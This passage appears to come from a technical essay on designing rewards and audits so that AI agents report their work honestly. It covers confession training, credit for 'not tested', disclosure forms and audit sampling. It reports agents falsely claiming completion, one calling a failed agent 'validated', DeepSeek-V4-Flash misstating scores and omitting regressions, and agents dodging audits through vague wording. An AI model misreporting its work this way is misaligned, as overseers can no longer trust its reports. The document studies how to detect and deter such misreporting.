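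In later tests, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to admit a specific failure instead of saying it was unsure. Results appeared to get worse on a test of deliberately poor performance, mostly in borderline cases where the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say why. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer developers' questions honestly but leave out problems they did not think to ask about.

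Admissions can be false too. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B with questions about traits such as inventing citations or promoting itself. The model's answers included admissions of four traits that nobody had trained it to have, on 17.5% to 20% of the questions about them. For two Qwen models, the rate was at most 2.5%. Training that rewards every admission without checking it could make false ones more common.

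The evidence does not show that *s* is always positive or always negative. Disclosures became rarer in the Google run, which penalized a disclosure, and more accurate when OpenAI rewarded them separately. Developers can most safely assume that a model's honesty in a given text depends on how that text is rewarded, and that the effect carries over somewhat to similar questions but may not extend further.

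### Withholding reward from claims that nobody can check

In the budget, the claims about the timeouts and about maintainability receive no reward. A single reward for the whole rollout would still reinforce an invented cause for the timeouts. To avoid this, the developer can leave the text of unrewarded claims out of the update, so that the update doesn't directly make that text more or less likely. The wording could still change indirectly, because the model uses the same weights to write everything else.

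One way to handle an unsupported claim is to defer it and check it again later, as a robotics system does in *GAMMA* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). One model watches a robot's camera feed and proposes short notes about what has happened, and a second model plans from those notes. A program applies a different check to each type of claim. If the first model reports that the robot has pressed a button but the camera still shows the button unpressed, the system defers the claim. The claim then has no effect, and the program checks it again at each later step. Meanwhile, the robot keeps trying to press the button.

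Liu and colleagues apply the same rule to their training data, which contains a note only where the images show the evidence for it. The robot completed 66% of its tasks, compared with 84% when given perfect instructions. The rule would leave many more gaps in a software agent's report, because the agent's claims are harder to check than claims about buttons and boxes, most of which a camera can settle within seconds.

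To avoid those gaps, the agent can keep an unchecked claim in its report and label it. For example, it can label its suspicion about the connection pool "suspected cause, not tested".

### How much credit "not tested" should earn

An agent that says it has not run the tests gives the reader something true and useful. If this earns nothing and "all tests pass" earns 1, however, the agent has a reason to guess. Suppose "not tested" earns a credit *h*, a caught false claim earns −4, and audits make no mistakes. An agent that thinks the tests have a probability *b* of passing does better by claiming that they pass when

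*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − 5*p*) > *h*

where *p* is the audit rate. The table shows how sure the agent must be before the claim pays.

| Credit for "not tested" | Audit rate 25% | Audit rate 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 36% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 90% |

At the lower audit rate, the credit strongly affects the agent's incentive to guess. When the developer checks every claim, the penalty already provides most of the deterrence.

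The credit for writing "not tested" must leave the agent a reason to run the tests. If admitting failure also earns *h*, an agent that runs the tests earns 1 if they pass and *h* if they fail. On average, this is *b*(1 − *h*) more than it would earn by writing "not tested". With *b* = 0.7, the gain is 0.56 for a credit of 0.2 and 0.35 for a credit of 0.5. The gain has to outweigh any penalty for long rollouts, and an agent that expects the tests to fail has little reason to run them. A log shows whether the agent had access to the tests and whether it tried to run them, so the developer can give the full credit only when testing was impossible.

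*AgentSWE*, the benchmark of agents that build other agents, limits this kind of credit. In one task, 10 of 100 points are for honest reporting. In one test, an agent that GPT-5.6 Sol had extended met none of the five required outcomes, but it reported that it was blocked and acknowledged what it had not done. Because of a cap for unmet requirements, it got only 2 points for honesty and scored 4 overall. The cap stops an agent from earning a good score through admissions alone, but 2 points are a weak incentive if a false claim has any chance of earning more.

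### Requiring agents to disclose gaps

Another remedy is a form with a field for unfinished work. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, tested one on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model read 100 synthetic logs in which an agent had started a broad database query that never returned, then answered a question that only this query could settle. In an earlier check, the model had recognized the missing data in all 100 logs when asked directly. In one condition, it also had to fill in a structured record, either listing open items or declaring that there were none.

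The model declared that nothing remained open in 71 of the 100 records, and in 70 in a second run. Including a space for open items on the form helped somewhat, since 29 records mentioned the missing result, compared with 5 when the form had no such space. But in the second run, 70 answers left out the missing result, and none of their records mentioned it. The required disclosure therefore gave readers no information that wasn't already in the answers.

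Adding "Be honest in your response" to the prompt changed the answers more, reducing the share that left out the gap from 73% to 9%. Most answers still used the outdated data but added a caveat. Rocchia tested a single model in one scenario, wrote the form and was the only human rater, so other forms may work better. Training could also change the result, because this experiment didn't reward accurate records.

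The statement "nothing remains open" is a claim that takes only a few words to make, so it needs a check like any other. Rocchia points out that the log can often provide that check, because a query that started and never returned contradicts the statement. If no record can settle it, the report should label it as the agent's own word. Required disclosures are most useful when a program can compare them with a list the agent did not write, such as the company's list of services.

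### Auditing success without teaching evasion

*AgentSWE* gives a reason to concentrate audits on claims of success. The records contradicted nine of the 40 reports that claimed completion (22.5%) and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure.

Some of the false reports were blatant. A judge gave Qwen3.6's web-research agent 5 points out of 100 and found no matching citations. One round later, Qwen3.6 called the agent complete and validated, and said every citation resolved. The count of false reports is conservative because it includes only those contradicted by records from development. Eleven of the newly built agents scored at least 90 on the examples their builders could see but averaged 9.9 on hidden ones.

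The sample of 21 is small, though, and finding zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%. These agents also had no reason to make false admissions, but they may have one if "not tested" earns credit.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that a model can gain by hiding things when its report decides what gets audited, which is a reason not to concentrate audits on claims of success. If the developer audits only reports that claim success, an agent can avoid audits by writing vaguely or leaving out the part that failed. In one of the nine false reports in *AgentSWE*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote that two tasks had scored zero in every round, although one of them had scored 36 and 22. The report also left out four tasks that had become worse, which an audit of its written claims alone would have missed.

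The conflict is smaller than it looks, because a few audits that ignore the report cost very little. Suppose a developer can afford 20 audits of the 61 reports:

| How the developer chooses | False reports found, on average |
|---|---|
| All 20 among claims of success | 4.5 |
| All 20 at random | 3.0 |
| 18 among claims of success, 2 at random | 4.3 |

Keeping a tenth of the audits random loses about 3% of the expected finds. Under Zhang and colleagues' formula, the random share may have to be much larger when audits are noisy, so a developer should treat a tenth as a starting point.

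The developer can also make it harder for the agent to avoid an audit through the wording of its report. The developer can draw up a list of required points from the task, not from the report, and ask the agent to mark each one as done, failed or not tested. If the agent leaves a point blank or answers vaguely, the developer treats it as a claim of success and applies the same audit rate and penalty. The agent then gains nothing by staying silent about the tests instead of falsely reporting "all tests pass". And if the developer selects rollouts for audit by whether they passed the cheap check, as Li and colleagues did, the wording of the report doesn't affect which rollouts are selected.

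Some random audits should cover every type of claim, including those that earn no reward, because they are the only way to notice false claims shifting from one type to another. The 30 load tests in the budget are too few to detect a shift quickly. If the share of false claims about causes rose from 40% to 60%, the next 30 audits would be expected to find 18 false claims instead of 12, a difference that could easily be chance. With 120 audits before the change and 120 after it, the same rise would be unlikely to be chance. But at 30 audits per 1,000 rollouts, the second set takes 4,000 rollouts to collect, and the model keeps learning during that time.
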